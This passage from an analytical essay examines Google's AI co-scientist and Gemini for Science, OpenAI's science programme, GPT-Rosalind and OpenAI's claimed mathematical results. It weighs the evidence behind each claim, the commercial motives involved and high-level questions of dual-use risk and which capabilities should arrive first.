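Laboratory experiments are better evidence, and the developers arranged three sets. The first concerned acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), a fast-growing blood cancer. Repurposing an existing drug for a new disease can save years, because doctors already know much about its safety. The researchers asked the co-scientist for existing drugs that might stop AML cells from multiplying, and for doses to try in an IC50 test. The IC50 is the concentration that halves the measured activity, in this case the cells' viability, so a lower IC50 means a more potent drug.

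Cancer specialists reviewed the proposals and chose which ones to test on AML cells in the laboratory. Of five drugs that already had some preclinical evidence, three, including binimetinib and pacritinib, reduced the cells' viability. The researchers also asked for candidates that nobody had linked to AML. One of these, KIRA6, worked in several AML cell lines at nanomolar concentrations (billionths of a mole per litre). But KIRA6 is a research compound, not an approved medicine, so it would lack the existing safety data that makes repurposing attractive. The 2026 version adds pairs of drugs that worked better together than their separate effects would suggest.

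Many substances that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in patients. The specialists' choices also make it hard to tell how much of the success is due to the system. To find out, one would have to test drugs that the same specialists had picked without the system's help. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), a paper on how strongly researchers may word claims about AI, states the justified conclusion modestly: the system generated candidates that received laboratory support "in expert-guided settings".

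### Scarring of the liver

In liver fibrosis, cells called myofibroblasts produce a build-up of scar tissue. Gary Peltz's group at Stanford asked the AI co-scientist for new hypotheses about epigenetic changes that help these cells form. These changes alter which genes a cell uses without altering the genes themselves. This task is harder than drug repurposing because the system has to find what a drug should act on in the cell before anyone can choose the drug.

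The system proposed three such targets. The Stanford group tested drugs aimed at them on organoids, tiny pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. Drugs aimed at these targets reduced scarring, and the researchers also saw liver cells regenerate. One of the drugs was vorinostat, which American regulators had already approved for cancer. TGFβ, a signal that promotes scarring, changes how the cells' DNA is packaged, and vorinostat reduced those changes by 91 per cent, according to Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026).

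That figure refers to an early step in scarring, not the amount of scar tissue in a patient's liver. An organoid also lacks a blood supply and most of the immune system. The result is a good reason to study vorinostat further, and because the drug is already approved, a trial of it would be easier to start than a trial of KIRA6.

A later study at Edinburgh used the system instead to look for an explanation of a known clinical problem. Galileo's *Ecco Co-Scientist, il "torneo" per scienziati (artificiali) di Google* reports that Filippo Menolascina's group wanted to know why resmetirom, a drug for a related liver disease called MASH, helps only some patients. The co-scientist combined scattered pharmacological evidence and suggested that a molecule called NLRP3 links inflammation to metabolism in the disease, which the group then confirmed by experiment. The value of this possible explanation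 will depend on whether doctors can use it to choose patients or add a second drug.

### Gene transfer in bacteria

The best-known test concerned how bacteria acquire genes from one another, including genes for antibiotic resistance. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, commonly have a head, or capsid, that holds the DNA and a tail that attaches to particular bacteria. *Hijacking the Hijackers*, an earlier study, describes stretches of DNA that sit in a bacterium's chromosome until a helper phage activates them, then copy themselves and travel to other bacteria inside phage-like particles. One family, called cf-PICIs, makes its own capsids. Researchers had found these elements in many species, which was puzzling because a tail fits only certain bacteria.

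José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial had found, but not yet published, that cf-PICIs attach to the tails of many different phages and so reach many kinds of bacteria. In Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, Penadés says they realised they had to set the system a question they had already explored, because otherwise they might have had to wait years to learn whether its answer was right. After two days, the co-scientist ranked the same explanation first. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) published the comparison in *Cell* as *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*.

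Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer. A commenter on Slashdot's *Google's AI Co-Scientist Solved a 10-Year Superbug Problem in Two Days* called the story "yet another AI lie". The objection is that Penadés's team had published a 2023 paper on how these elements steal phage tails, and that the system had received it. The team then believed an element could use only tails from phages infecting the same cell, but later discovered that the elements also pick up tails floating outside the cell. The system may therefore have reached the right answer because it overlooked the assumption that had held the researchers back.

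Penadés accepts that all the pieces had already been published, but says they were in different places and the system put them together. He has also said that the other four hypotheses on its list made sense, and that his group is now working on one they had never considered.

The reply answers the charge of copying, since the 2023 paper did not contain the final answer. But the result is less dramatic than "ten years in two days" suggests. Much of the decade went into experiments, and the system performed none. The researchers had also learned by then which question to ask, and a well-chosen question narrows the search a great deal. The hypothesis the group had not considered will be a better test, because nobody knew the answer in advance.

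### From prototype to Gemini for Science

In February 2025 Google offered the co-scientist to selected testers. Fifteen months later, on the day the *Nature* paper appeared, Google announced Gemini for Science at its annual developer conference. The package has three experimental tools. Hypothesis Generation is built on the co-scientist. Computational Discovery writes and scores thousands of versions of a piece of scientific software. Literature Insights searches papers and arranges the results in tables. A further component, Science Skills, connects AI agents to more than 30 databases and tools in the life sciences, including the AlphaFold database.

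Computational Discovery draws partly on Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a system with its own *Nature* paper. Tech Times reports that ERA produced 14 models for forecasting Covid-19 hospital admissions that outperformed the US CDC's combined forecast. A program can check each of ERA's attempts immediately, as Lean does with formal proofs, whereas the co-scientist has to rely on simulated debates.

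Kohli and Matias introduced Google's package in *Gemini for Science*, writing that a new era of discovery "won't come from narrow, specialized models, but general agents". Kohli's own group had produced AlphaFold, a specialized model, and a month earlier Hassabis had told Abram that he would have liked many more systems like it.

In an interview the day after the conference's opening speeches, Nickson's *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything* (2026), Hassabis described the co-scientist as something like a fine-tuned Gemini with extra tools. The 2025 paper reports no fine-tuning, so he was presumably speaking loosely. Asked whether the commercial success of generative AI hampered the effort to cure disease, he said it did not. He said chatbots and assistants pay for the science, as he also told Fortune, and produce technology that scientists can use, although he would like to see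 more work in medicine. His argument uses a commercial reason to support a mission reason.

The pharmaceutical company Daiichi Sankyo, Bayer's crop science business and the US national laboratories have had early access to a business version of the co-scientist. The payments company Klarna uses AlphaEvolve, the other system behind Computational Discovery, to improve its machine-learning models.

### Assistant or replacement

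Google has consistently presented the system as help for scientists. Its 2025 announcement called it an "assistive tool for scientists". Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) calls AI "an amplifier of human ingenuity", and Kohli and Matias prefer "force multiplier". The usual argument is that scientists need such help because there are more papers than anyone can read, and many discoveries depend on connecting fields that few people know equally well. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) adds that the system is "not a replacement for scientific or clinical expertise". It also says that users are responsible for decisions they make with the system, which reads like a disclaimer of liability.

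In 2025, Gottweis and colleagues wrote that they did not aim to automate science completely. Google's system, the AI co-scientist, was for thinking with a scientist in the loop, and they contrasted it with two others. Coscientist, a similarly named chemistry system by Boiko and colleagues, operates laboratory equipment directly. The AI Scientist, by Lu and colleagues, handles everything from choosing a problem to writing the paper.

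By August 2026 Google's system had gained most of the abilities that had distinguished the other two systems. Le Fil IA's *L'IA co-chercheuse de Google DeepMind planifie désormais des expériences* (2026), summarising a report in The Decoder, says that the co-scientist can plan experiments, control laboratory equipment and write scientific papers. DeepMind tested the extended version in three fields. In one it made new materials, and in another it independently developed an AI architecture for medical use.

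The early division of labour between people and the system seems to have followed what Gemini could do at the time, rather than a choice about capabilities. People ran the experiments because the system couldn't, and they chose among its ideas because its ratings were not reliable enough to act on alone. If Google had chosen this limit as a matter of priorities, one would expect it to have given a reason and kept to the limit for some time. The 2025 paper instead described linking the system with automated laboratories in a closed loop as a future step.

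Presenting the system as an assistant still has some effect. Google built an interface through which scientists can correct the system, and had specialists choose which drugs to test. A company advertising a replacement for scientists might not have taken either step. Medicines will also need trials in people whatever the software can do, as Hassabis stressed to Nickson. But scientists can remain in charge of a project while the system takes over more of its steps, so the word "assistant" does not indicate which capabilities Google will leave undeveloped.

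### Hazardous research goals

The AI co-scientist could suggest harmful experiments, so it checks each research goal for safety before starting and refuses goals it classifies as dangerous. The reflection agent also checks safety and ethics when it reviews each hypothesis, since a harmless question can lead to a harmful idea. The system monitors the overall direction of the research while it runs.

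To test the checks, Gottweis and colleagues assembled 1,200 deliberately hazardous research goals across many scientific topics. The system rejected them all, which shows that it recognises requests whose danger is apparent from the wording. The test shows less about how the system would handle someone who splits a harmful project into several innocent-looking questions, or research whose results are equally useful for medicine and weapons.

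Before the wider release in 2026, Google DeepMind also commissioned independent evaluations of how people might misuse the system in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields, because it had proved capable in the life and physical sciences. The company then built classifiers, programs that flag unethical research goals and limit unsafe information in the answers. The announcement did not include the results, so outsiders cannot judge how much risk the evaluations found or how much of it the classifiers removed.

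### The four questions

When Google launched Gemini for Science, Kohli and Matias compared general agents with narrow models and favoured the agents because they expected more discoveries from them. They did not ask which should come first for safety. The 2025 paper and the May 2026 announcements contain no requirement to delay any capability until the co-scientist arrives.

Google's concern with timing is mainly about doing research faster. The 2026 announcement describes the search for good hypotheses as a bottleneck that the system is meant to clear. Faster research on antibiotic resistance would be valuable at any time, and Google did not argue that it should come before more capable general models.

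The safety measures lower the risks of the co-scientist itself. A tool that finds treatments faster might also help people respond to an engineered disease, which would begin to justify developing it before other capabilities. Google did not make that argument in these announcements.

Google held the system back from general use for more than a year while researchers at over 100 institutions tried it, then opened access gradually. This delayed a science tool while Gemini kept improving. The co-scientist depends on the general model it runs on. Gottweis and colleagues write that its design would work with other language models and should benefit from newer ones such as Gemini 3. The surest way for Google to improve the co-scientist is therefore to improve Gemini, which would also advance the kind of AI development that the August version carried out.

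## OpenAI for Science

OpenAI began its science work with a general model, whereas Google turned to general-purpose models after years of building specialised ones. On 2 September 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, announced that he was starting a group called OpenAI for Science to build "the next great scientific instrument", an AI-powered platform that would speed up discovery (Weil, 2025).

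DeepMind had begun work on proteins nine years earlier. Weil attributed the timing of OpenAI's programme to the progress of its models, calling GPT-5, released the month before, "clearly a new threshold". The Decoder's *OpenAI builds 'AI for Science' team to advance computational discovery* reported that many people thought GPT-5 had fallen short of its marketing, that critics were questioning how much OpenAI invested relative to its revenue, and that a science programme let the company compete more directly with Google DeepMind. The two accounts are compatible, because a weak model could not have given scientists much help, and OpenAI had more reason to advertise that help while its reputation was suffering.

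### Four early examples

Weil supported his claim with four examples of uneven quality. In the first, GPT-5 Pro spent 17 minutes on an open problem in convex optimisation, the mathematics of finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. It improved a bound (a proven limit on how a method behaves) by 50 per cent. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, chose the problem and checked the proof. In the second example, GPT-5 outlined proofs and suggested extensions for a paper on quantum field theory.

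In the third example, OpenAI and the company Retro Biosciences had used a custom model, not GPT-5, to redesign proteins related to stem cells. Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, noted that the result was several months old and came from a small model that did not reason step by step. The result is better evidence about specialised models than about a new threshold.

The fourth came from the biologist Derya Unutmaz. He gave GPT-5 measurements of nearly 1,300 metabolites, small molecules involved in the body's chemistry, from 150 patients with ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome) and 100 healthy people. His group had needed more than a month to analyse the data. By his account, GPT-5 took under five minutes, reproduced almost all the group's conclusions and found things the group had missed. The group had already published a paper on these patients, so the model might already have had the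 answers, but this is less likely because Unutmaz did not name the disease in the first run. The new findings were hypotheses, and GPT-5's summary listed experiments needed to check them.

### The team

Weil wanted a small group of academics to work alongside a few AI researchers. The academics had to be world-class in their fields, "completely AI-pilled" (convinced of AI's potential) and great science communicators. The last requirement is unusual for a research post and suggests that publicity was part of the plan from the start.

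One of the first to join was Alex Lupsasca, a physicist who studies black holes and who kept his professorship at Vanderbilt University. According to The Decoder, he thought AI was far from matching human researchers until he tried GPT-5 Pro. After a little preparation, the model took about half an hour to rediscover the central symmetry in one of his papers. As in Penadés's test of the AI co-scientist, Lupsasca already knew the answer, so he knew which question to ask.

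Weil described the group in March 2026 on the policy podcast Accelerate Science Now, in the episode *Kevin Weil (OpenAI)*. "First and foremost, we're an AI research team," he said, and the group's job was to make OpenAI's models better, particularly for scientists. It hired practising mathematicians, physicists and biologists because they could teach the models things that ordinary AI researchers could not. Weil, who had left a doctorate in physics, admitted that he could not use GPT-5.4 to do physics anywhere near the level that a colleague who worked on black holes reached with the same model.

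The group's first product, Prism, used AI to help scientists write papers in LaTeX, a typesetting language for documents with many formulas. Weil, who had worked on Twitter and Instagram, wanted tools that solved scientists' everyday problems. The team might also attempt ambitious discoveries of its own, partly because it would learn how to improve the product by using it. But its mission, he said, was to see "100 scientists win 100 Nobel Prizes using our technology".

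Unlike the AlphaFold team, the physicists in Weil's group improved a model that OpenAI also sells for writing, coding and other tasks, so a gain in science could improve its performance on those tasks too as soon as the company released the model.

### Work with the national laboratories

OpenAI also worked with American government laboratories. The Department of Energy, which runs them, has a programme called the Genesis Mission to combine AI with the laboratories' supercomputers, experiments and manufacturing. In December 2025 Weil discussed it with Brian Spears, who leads AI work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and helps direct the mission. Nicholson (2025), who works in global affairs at OpenAI, summarised the conversation for the company in *OpenAI Forum Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Breakthroughs*.

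Spears had asked an earlier model, o1, about a shock wave of a million atmospheres hitting stainless steel. It gave a textbook explanation, then wrote out the equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy in a form suited to computer simulation. It also mentioned Hydra, Livermore's export-controlled simulation program, which takes years to learn, but could not run it. In a long exchange about noisy plots and unstable numbers, a later model helped calculate a shape for the boundary between hot and cold fusion fuel that would carry heat into the cold part. The calculation simplified the process, but it was useful as a starting point for the laboratory's much more expensive simulations.

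Spears said that models use the language of physics fluently but often cannot tell when they have produced something meaningful until a person corrects them. This limits how much work the laboratories can give them. Agents can set up thousands of simulations and write the programs that process the results, but people are still responsible for checking them.

It is also hard to judge the risks of this work from the label "science". OpenAI had put one of its leading models on Venado, a classified supercomputer, and Nicholson describes the Genesis Mission as having explicit national-security stakes. Livermore studies fusion energy and also designs nuclear weapons, and the physics of shocked metal and hot, compressed fuel matters for both. Someone trying to develop protective technologies sooner would want to know which kind of work the model was speeding up, but that is hard for outsiders to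 find out because the machine is classified.

### After Weil's departure

Weil left OpenAI between 10 March 2026, when he recorded the podcast, and 29 April, when Accelerate Science Now released it with a note that he had left the company. OpenAI announced a series of models for the life sciences on 16 April.

OpenAI continued its science work after he left. In July the company began giving academics free access to its best models as part of a $250 million initiative, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026). The initiative also included $50 million in AI resources for a group of universities. That month OpenAI also announced support for several Energy Department projects. In November it opened a science blog for its own researchers and outside scientists. One of the first posts described how GPT-6 Astra helped with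 a proposed way to define the Standard Model, physicists' theory of the known particles, on a grid of points.

These launches make it unlikely that OpenAI cut back on science as a whole, but they are weaker evidence about what happened to the group Weil built. A company can dissolve a team and continue its work elsewhere, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold, and OpenAI can run a subscription scheme for academics without employing black-hole physicists.

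### The reasons OpenAI gave

Weil's September 2025 announcement contained most of the reasons OpenAI has given since. One was benefit to humanity: "Few domains hold as much promise for improving lives as science." He named no particular disease or technology, but later announcements did. When OpenAI launched its life-science models, it cited the 10 to 15 years a new drug takes to reach American patients and the 300 million people worldwide with rare diseases, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

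Another reason was to demonstrate what the models could do. "We want to prove that AI models are ready to accelerate fundamental science," Weil wrote. DeepMind had a similar motive when it chose protein folding, but an independent contest tested its results, whereas Weil began with examples that he and his colleagues had selected. The requirement that the academics be good communicators fits this reason best.

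He also appealed to national interest. Discovery, he wrote, improves everything from daily life to national security and global GDP, and "Innovation is the reason the US leads the world." OpenAI has taken this argument to Washington in its policy newsletter. Its *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026), published that January, reported almost 8.4 million messages a week on advanced science and mathematics from roughly 1.3 million users, or six or seven messages each. According to Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026), OpenAI used the report to ask policymakers for more training in AI, more open data and wider access to the strongest models. OpenAI wanted open data to speed up science, whereas IFP had recommended opening scientific data as a way to change the order in which capabilities arrive.

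The reason OpenAI has stated most directly is its mission, which it describes as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. *Our new blog for science*, dated 15 November 2026, called faster discovery "one of the most impactful ways we can work toward that goal". That sentence leaves room for other ways and does not say that science should come before them. It also presents science as a way to make AGI beneficial, whereas DeepMind's founding slogan put general intelligence first and its uses afterwards. OpenAI could have used that difference to argue, for instance, that science should mature before AGI arrives, but the sentence does not make that argument.

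In July 2026 OpenAI added a reason about who should have a capability. *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) says the benefits of the best AI "should not be concentrated in a few companies and well-resourced labs". This has some bearing on safety for those who, like MacAskill, worry about a few organisations gaining too much power, but OpenAI applied it to the pace and fairness of research.

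### Sharing in the value of discoveries

OpenAI has been open about wanting to earn money from science. In January 2026 its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, described ways for the company to take a share of the value of discoveries made with its models, including licences, intellectual property agreements and outcome-based pricing (Buntz, *Sam Altman says a machine for scientific discovery is closer than he expected*).

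Outcome-based pricing means the customer pays according to the result. In a hypothetical deal, a drug company might pay little to use the model but owe OpenAI $20 million if a candidate the model suggested reached late-stage trials, or a percentage of sales if it reached the market. This could help a small laboratory that cannot afford a large bill in advance. It would also give OpenAI a reason to prefer discoveries that somebody can sell, such as cancer drugs. A theorem would bring in no revenue, and a vaccine for a disease that mainly affects poor countries would bring in little.

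The plan seems to conflict with later comments by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the podcast *Cheeky Pint*. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI multiplie les découvertes scientifiques, et certains chercheurs parlent d'une « bombe géante »*, he thought humanity deserved access to fundamental knowledge and that OpenAI should not keep a major scientific discovery secret. The two are compatible if the company publishes basic results and charges for applied ones. The boundary between basic and applied results is not always clear, since a newly discovered way that a gene causes disease is both basic knowledge and a possible drug target. Altman also confirmed that OpenAI had discoveries it had not yet published. Some academics had complained about how the company credits earlier work and checks its results, and he said he understood the criticism of how it publishes.

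Free access also has a commercial use. Outlook Business' *OpenAI's push into research labs explained* presents the academic scheme as a way to embed OpenAI's technology in research and strengthen its long-term position. A doctoral student who learns to analyse data with ChatGPT may well ask for it in a later job at a drug company. Weil said in March that scientific tools are not a massive industry and get little support. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to be spending $250 million mainly to sell software to academics. The value of their discoveries, or of the habits they take elsewhere, is a better explanation.

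### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI also has a model made for biology, GPT-Rosalind, which appears to belong to the series announced in April 2026. OpenAI describes it as a "purpose-built life-science model" that reasons across biological evidence, data, specialised tools and complex workflows, in areas such as genomics and drug discovery. It is less narrow than AlphaFold and closer to a general assistant that has specialised in one science and can use other tools.

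In one project, the company PerturbAI and the institute Scripps Research used thousands of agents running on GPT-Rosalind to analyse existing data from millions of mouse brain cells. The data recorded the effects of disrupting particular genes, and the agents compared these effects with the scientific literature to suggest biological mechanisms. The analysis took 32 minutes, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026). That time excludes the experiments that produced the data and those still needed to test the suggestions.

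OpenAI offers the model to "qualified research organizations" but does not define the phrase in its short description. The most likely reason for the restriction is dual use. A model that can connect a genetic change with its effects and operate molecular design tools might help someone make a pathogen more dangerous as well as treat a disease. IFP recommends that DNA synthesis firms screen their customers in a similar way. The restriction may also have a commercial motive, since it suits a company that wants to negotiate individual contracts with drug makers.

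Limited access can determine which users get a capability first, but it doesn't change the order in which capabilities are developed. If vaccine developers and public health laboratories get a biological capability a year before everyone else, they can use that year to prepare defences against its misuse. Hassabis made the same argument about letting defenders fix software before a general release. The argument would apply to GPT-Rosalind only if its early users were working on protection, but OpenAI's examples are genomics and drug discovery in general. Most drug discovery has nothing to do with engineered diseases, so giving a company developing a heart drug a year's head start would not help the world prepare for them.

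The restriction also matters less if general models catch up. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the GPT-6 family could design new proteins using only reasoning and ordinary programming tools. An internal research model matched or beat specialised models on many of the design tasks. In laboratory tests with the company Onava, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to five targets. Specialised models still helped supply amino acid sequences and choose which candidates to test, and predicting a complete protein structure remained a clear weakness.

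OpenAI welcomed this result because researchers would no longer need to learn and coordinate several specialised programs. But the expertise needed to run those programs is also a barrier to misuse, so removing the need for it makes access rules harder to rely on. Suppose OpenAI gives only selected organisations a protein-design model, expecting to keep it from others for two years, and a general model gains the same ability after six months. Their head start then lasts six months unless OpenAI also restricts the general model. OpenAI could train that model to refuse dangerous requests, but this is harder than checking a list of customers, since requests to design a medicine and to design a toxin can look very similar.

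### Free access for 200,000 researchers

On 29 July 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, which would give 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers free access to its most advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reported that each would get a year of roughly what ChatGPT Pro subscribers get for $200 a month, and could invite four collaborators from the same institution. More than 13,000 people applied in the first wave, representing up to 65,000 places, and OpenAI held a lottery for the first 10,000.

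On 16 November OpenAI doubled the number of researchers covered to 200,000, as it explained in *Broadening access to AI for scientists*. It would award 50,000 new grants in order of application, each covering the recipient and up to two collaborators. The typical new grant is smaller than before because it provides ChatGPT Plus, a cheaper subscription than Pro. By default OpenAI does not train its models on data shared through the scheme.

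The largest part of the scheme now goes to whoever applies first, and the scheme gives no priority to particular sciences or to defensive research. That is a reasonable way to spread a general tool widely, but a funder who wanted particular capabilities to arrive early would more likely reserve places for, say, vaccine researchers or people working on software security.

### How scientists used ChatGPT

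The scheme also gave OpenAI data for a study of how scientists use its models. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examined more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics who joined the summer pilot. To protect participants' privacy, software sorted the messages into activities such as reading, coding and data analysis, and the researchers saw only the categories. They also surveyed 251 participants.

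According to the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi's account of the figures, reading and learning made up 28 per cent of the average scientist's scientific messages, and writing and communication 27 per cent. About 68 per cent of scientists had used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas, which the researchers defined as sending at least three such messages. In about 23 per cent of the messages about ideas, the scientist asked the model to propose a research question. In most of the others, the scientist supplied a problem or idea for the model to work on. Scientists followed up about a third of requests by asking for clarification, checking or changes.

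The respondents estimated that the same work would take about 1.9 times as long without AI. The ratio was highest for writing research software, at 2.83, and lowest for administration, at 1.35. Of the respondents, 98 per cent expected faster discovery in their field. For a hypothetical discovery that would take ten years without AI, half expected it to take four to seven years with AI, and about 22 per cent expected three years or less. Mathematicians and statisticians were the most optimistic, and engineers were much less so.

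Speeding up one activity has a limited effect on the whole. If an activity takes up a share s of the work and AI makes it k times as fast, the work as a whole becomes

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times as fast. Suppose a biologist spends a quarter of a 40-hour project on programming, and AI makes this 2.83 times as fast. The 10 hours of programming shrink to about 3.5, the other 30 hours stay the same, and the project is only about 1.19 times as fast. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that gains in some tasks may do little for scientific progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, a Google study that included a survey of more than 600 scientists, found signs of such bottlenecks. Their respondents reported saving nearly seven hours a week, but also a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a great need to check results.

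The OpenAI study has several weaknesses. Its participants had applied for free access to an AI product, so it is unsurprising that nearly all of them expected AI to help. Nobody checked by hand whether the software had classified the messages correctly. The study had not been peer reviewed, and its three authors all work for OpenAI, one as a paid contractor. They also thank Friar, the finance chief, for feedback.

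The productivity figures are the least reliable, because they come from people's guesses about how long their work would otherwise have taken. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville thinks people, and AI enthusiasts especially, are bad at judging their own productivity, according to a *Nature* report relayed by 许 (2026) in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*. About 45 per cent of those surveyed named the time spent checking and correcting answers as a difficulty.

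Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant, warned that scientists who get ideas from AI may all end up on the same popular topics. More than a quarter of the scientists had used AI to evaluate manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid this in peer review. Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT* (2026) reports that Zhicheng Lin, who studies research methods at Yonsei University, was surprised that scientists used AI mainly to work faster and develop ideas, and less to improve their reports and the accuracy of their results.

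According to the message counts, which are more reliable than the estimates, reading and writing made up over half of what these scientists did with ChatGPT. Lawyers, students and marketing departments use the same skills. Giving ChatGPT to scientists therefore mostly extends general abilities to a new group of people, and is a poor way to advance scientific capabilities ahead of others.

### The four questions

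OpenAI has not ranked capabilities when explaining its science work. In September 2025, Weil said that few domains hold as much promise as science, but he did not suggest that the others should wait. He also declined to rank fields within science. When the podcast's host asked which less familiar fields were especially ready for AI, Weil challenged the host to name one that was not.

Weil's reasoning about timing rested on GPT-5, which he thought had made the programme possible. After that, OpenAI focused on speed. The study of scientists measured how much sooner discoveries might come, and OpenAI promised that the academic scheme would accelerate research while keeping researchers in control. Speeding up every field at once leaves the order of discoveries roughly unchanged.

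OpenAI's reasons that come closest to safety are its wish to spread the benefits of AI widely and the caution that probably explains the limits on GPT-Rosalind. These reasons conflict, because one favours wider access and the other favours restricting it. To turn them into a view about which capabilities should come first, OpenAI would need to say which it would share widely and which it would restrict. Its work on Venado adds national security as a further purpose, which has its own implications for who should get a capability first.

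OpenAI has held back one science model from general use and committed substantial resources to scientists. Neither step required it to delay a general model. Weil's scientists were there to strengthen the general models. OpenAI also plans to build an automated researcher, and a model that can plan experiments, write code and test ideas would be a good foundation for it.

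## OpenAI's mathematical results and its plan for an automated researcher

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had built an automated research intern and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Two days later it published a solution to one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The plan for an automated researcher has stages and dates, which OpenAI for Science never had. How much the solution reveals about OpenAI's priorities depends on what kind of model produced it.

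### From a deleted post to Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's record in research mathematics began badly. In 2025, a post about GPT-5 and problems posed by Paul Erdős drew public objections from Hassabis and the AI scientist Yann LeCun, and its author deleted it. The mathematician Thomas Bloom called the claims "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem*.

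In May 2026 OpenAI published its next result, on the unit distance problem, with commentary from Bloom and other mathematicians. The problem asks how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that the best arrangements looked like square grids, but the company's model found a family of arrangements that does better. OpenAI's *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* traces the main ideas to algebraic number theory, a distant part of mathematics. In August the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which included new limits on how densely spheres can be packed in many dimensions.

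The Navier–Stokes equations came next. They apply Newton's second law to fluids, treating a fluid as continuous rather than as separate molecules. The question is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, even though viscosity tends to smooth the motion. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

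OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a flow that breaks down. A vortex spirals inwards and stretches until it is long and thin, speeding up as it shrinks while the total energy stays finite. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth outside force acts on it. Clay's official wording allows such a force in the versions that assert a breakdown, so the result answers the prize question as Clay posed it. The result leaves open whether a flow can break down without an outside force.

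OpenAI had started training a new internal model on 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. The researchers then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result and chose the best ideas to share between groups. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

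The rumour concerned Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had solved a version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI took up Navier–Stokes after learning that the pair were using a specific method on a related problem. OpenAI denied this. It acknowledged that their Euler result came first and said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen their work before it was public. But it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raised the wider question of whether scientists can safely use the big laboratories' tools for unpublished work.

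### The October releases

On 6 October OpenAI put hundreds of manuscripts by the internal model on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, they offered solutions or progress on 372 major problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that many of the proofs have Lean versions and that more will follow. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

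Three larger results followed on 26 October. In mathematics, the model produced a claimed proof, in every dimension, of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves behave as they spread. According to OpenAI, the proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how small a set can be if it contains a line segment pointing in every direction. In computer science, the model produced a claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). In physics, it produced a claimed rigorous proof that certain quantum field theories exist in four dimensions, including quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together.

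OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* called these manuscripts "a form of raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to study them, and the experts recommended a different procedure for each field. OpenAI released the mathematics at once for anybody to explain. It also released the computer science, which a group led by Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams would verify and explain. It gave the physics to a group led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, which would decide whether to publish the model's output.

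According to Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Sztuczna inteligencja dokonuje odkryć. Jak ułożyć współpracę między AI a akademią?*, the scientists who write about OpenAI's results work unpaid, sign no confidentiality agreements and speak for themselves. They get credit for their writing but not for the discoveries, and OpenAI claims no academic credit.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The computer science result, one of the three, concerns a kind of problem called 3-SAT. Suppose a host is choosing guests for a party, and each friend has made three wishes, such as "invite Ana", "invite Ben" and "leave out Carl". The host must satisfy at least one wish per friend. With 30 possible guests there are about a billion guest lists, and each extra guest doubles the number, so trying every list for n guests takes about 2^n steps.

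Researchers have long had quicker methods, but the exponent has always remained a fixed fraction of n. Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999 that this was unavoidable. They hypothesized that, for some number c greater than zero, every method for solving 3-SAT needs about 2^(c × n) steps in the worst case. If they are right, better methods might reduce the fraction, but never below c.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the refutation in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a much smaller factor, the new algorithm takes about

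2^(K × n × log log n / √log n)

steps, where K is a constant. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually drops below any c that one could name.

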